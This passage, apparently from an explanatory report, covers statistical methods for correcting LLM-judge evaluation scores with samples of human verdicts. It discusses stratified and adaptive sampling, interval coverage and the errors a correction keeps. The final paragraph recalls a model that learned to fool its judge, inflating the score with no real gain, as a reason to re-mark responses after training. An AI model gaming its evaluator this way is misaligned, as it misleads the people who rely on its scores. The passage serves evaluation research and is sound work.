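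When people marked a quarter of the items in three collections of human preferences, this plan was equivalent to a saving factor of 1.07 to 1.62. Correcting a plain random sample afterwards gave almost the same range. Adding the correction to the grouped estimate reduced its squared error by only another 1.0% to 3.5%, even with the best possible weights, because both methods use the same information.

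The gains were larger on AttributedQA, where people decide whether the cited evidence supports an answer. The factor was nearly 3 for one of the 19 systems tested. It exceeded the factor-of-two limit because checking an answer against its evidence is easier than finding both.

More ambitious plans were less reliable. One assigned more human verdicts to groups where the judge's scores suggested more uncertainty. Compared with dividing the verdicts equally among the groups, it halved the squared error for one AttributedQA system but raised it by 72% for another. The judge's scores suggested almost no uncertainty in the second system's highest-scoring group, so the plan cut that group's human verdicts from 25 to 5, although people had rejected 23% of its answers.

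Liu and colleagues also tried spending part of the budget on a pilot to learn where people's verdicts varied most. The best version based its sampling on a compromise between the pilot results and the checker's output, and was more accurate than sampling guided by the checker alone for 17 of the 19 systems. On the preference data, it was better in only one of eight comparisons. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the true score only 88% to 94% of the time, because the pilot results influenced both the later sampling and the final average.

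More accurate scores did not always lead to a better choice of system either. With 250 human verdicts per system, the plan based on the checker's uncertainty reduced the error for 13 of the 19 systems, but it identified the best system in 97.2% of trials, compared with 99.1% for equal shares. Equal shares are therefore a better starting point for a buyer choosing a model. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) develops a correction for leaderboards that use earlier votes to decide which models people compare next.

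In an instruction-following test, a single yes-or-no verdict from the judge would sort responses into only two groups. Grouping them by the number of criteria the judge marks as failed would use more of its information. People could then grade some responses from each group, such as those with no reported failures and those with one.

### Errors that the correction keeps

The corrected score estimates the score the same people would have given if they had marked every response against the same rubric. If the leisure-centre rubric lacks the criterion about refunds, both the people and the judge will pass an email that promises a refund, and the correction won't change the score because their verdicts match. An unrealistic prompt causes a similar problem, since more verdicts give a more precise score on a request that no manager would make.

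Mistakes in the human verdicts also remain, and the extra precision can make them more misleading. Suppose a model's true pass rate is 80%, but the human markers wrongly pass a fifth of its failures. They will report a pass rate of about 84%. With 200 human verdicts alone, the 95% interval runs from about 79% to 89% and includes the true rate. Adding a judge whose verdicts have a correlation of 0.9 with theirs narrows the interval to between 82% and 86%, which excludes the true rate. Using model-made reference verdicts in place of human ones, as *RubricEval* does, carries the same risk.

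A correction can also go out of date. In the earlier example of a model that learned to fool its judge, the true pass rate stayed at 50% while the judge's score rose from 55% to 62.5%. Human verdicts from before training would show that the judge's score was 5 points too high, but subtracting 5 points from both scores would still leave a false gain of 7.5 points. People would have to mark a new sample of responses after training to discover that the score was now 12.5 points too high and the model had not improved.
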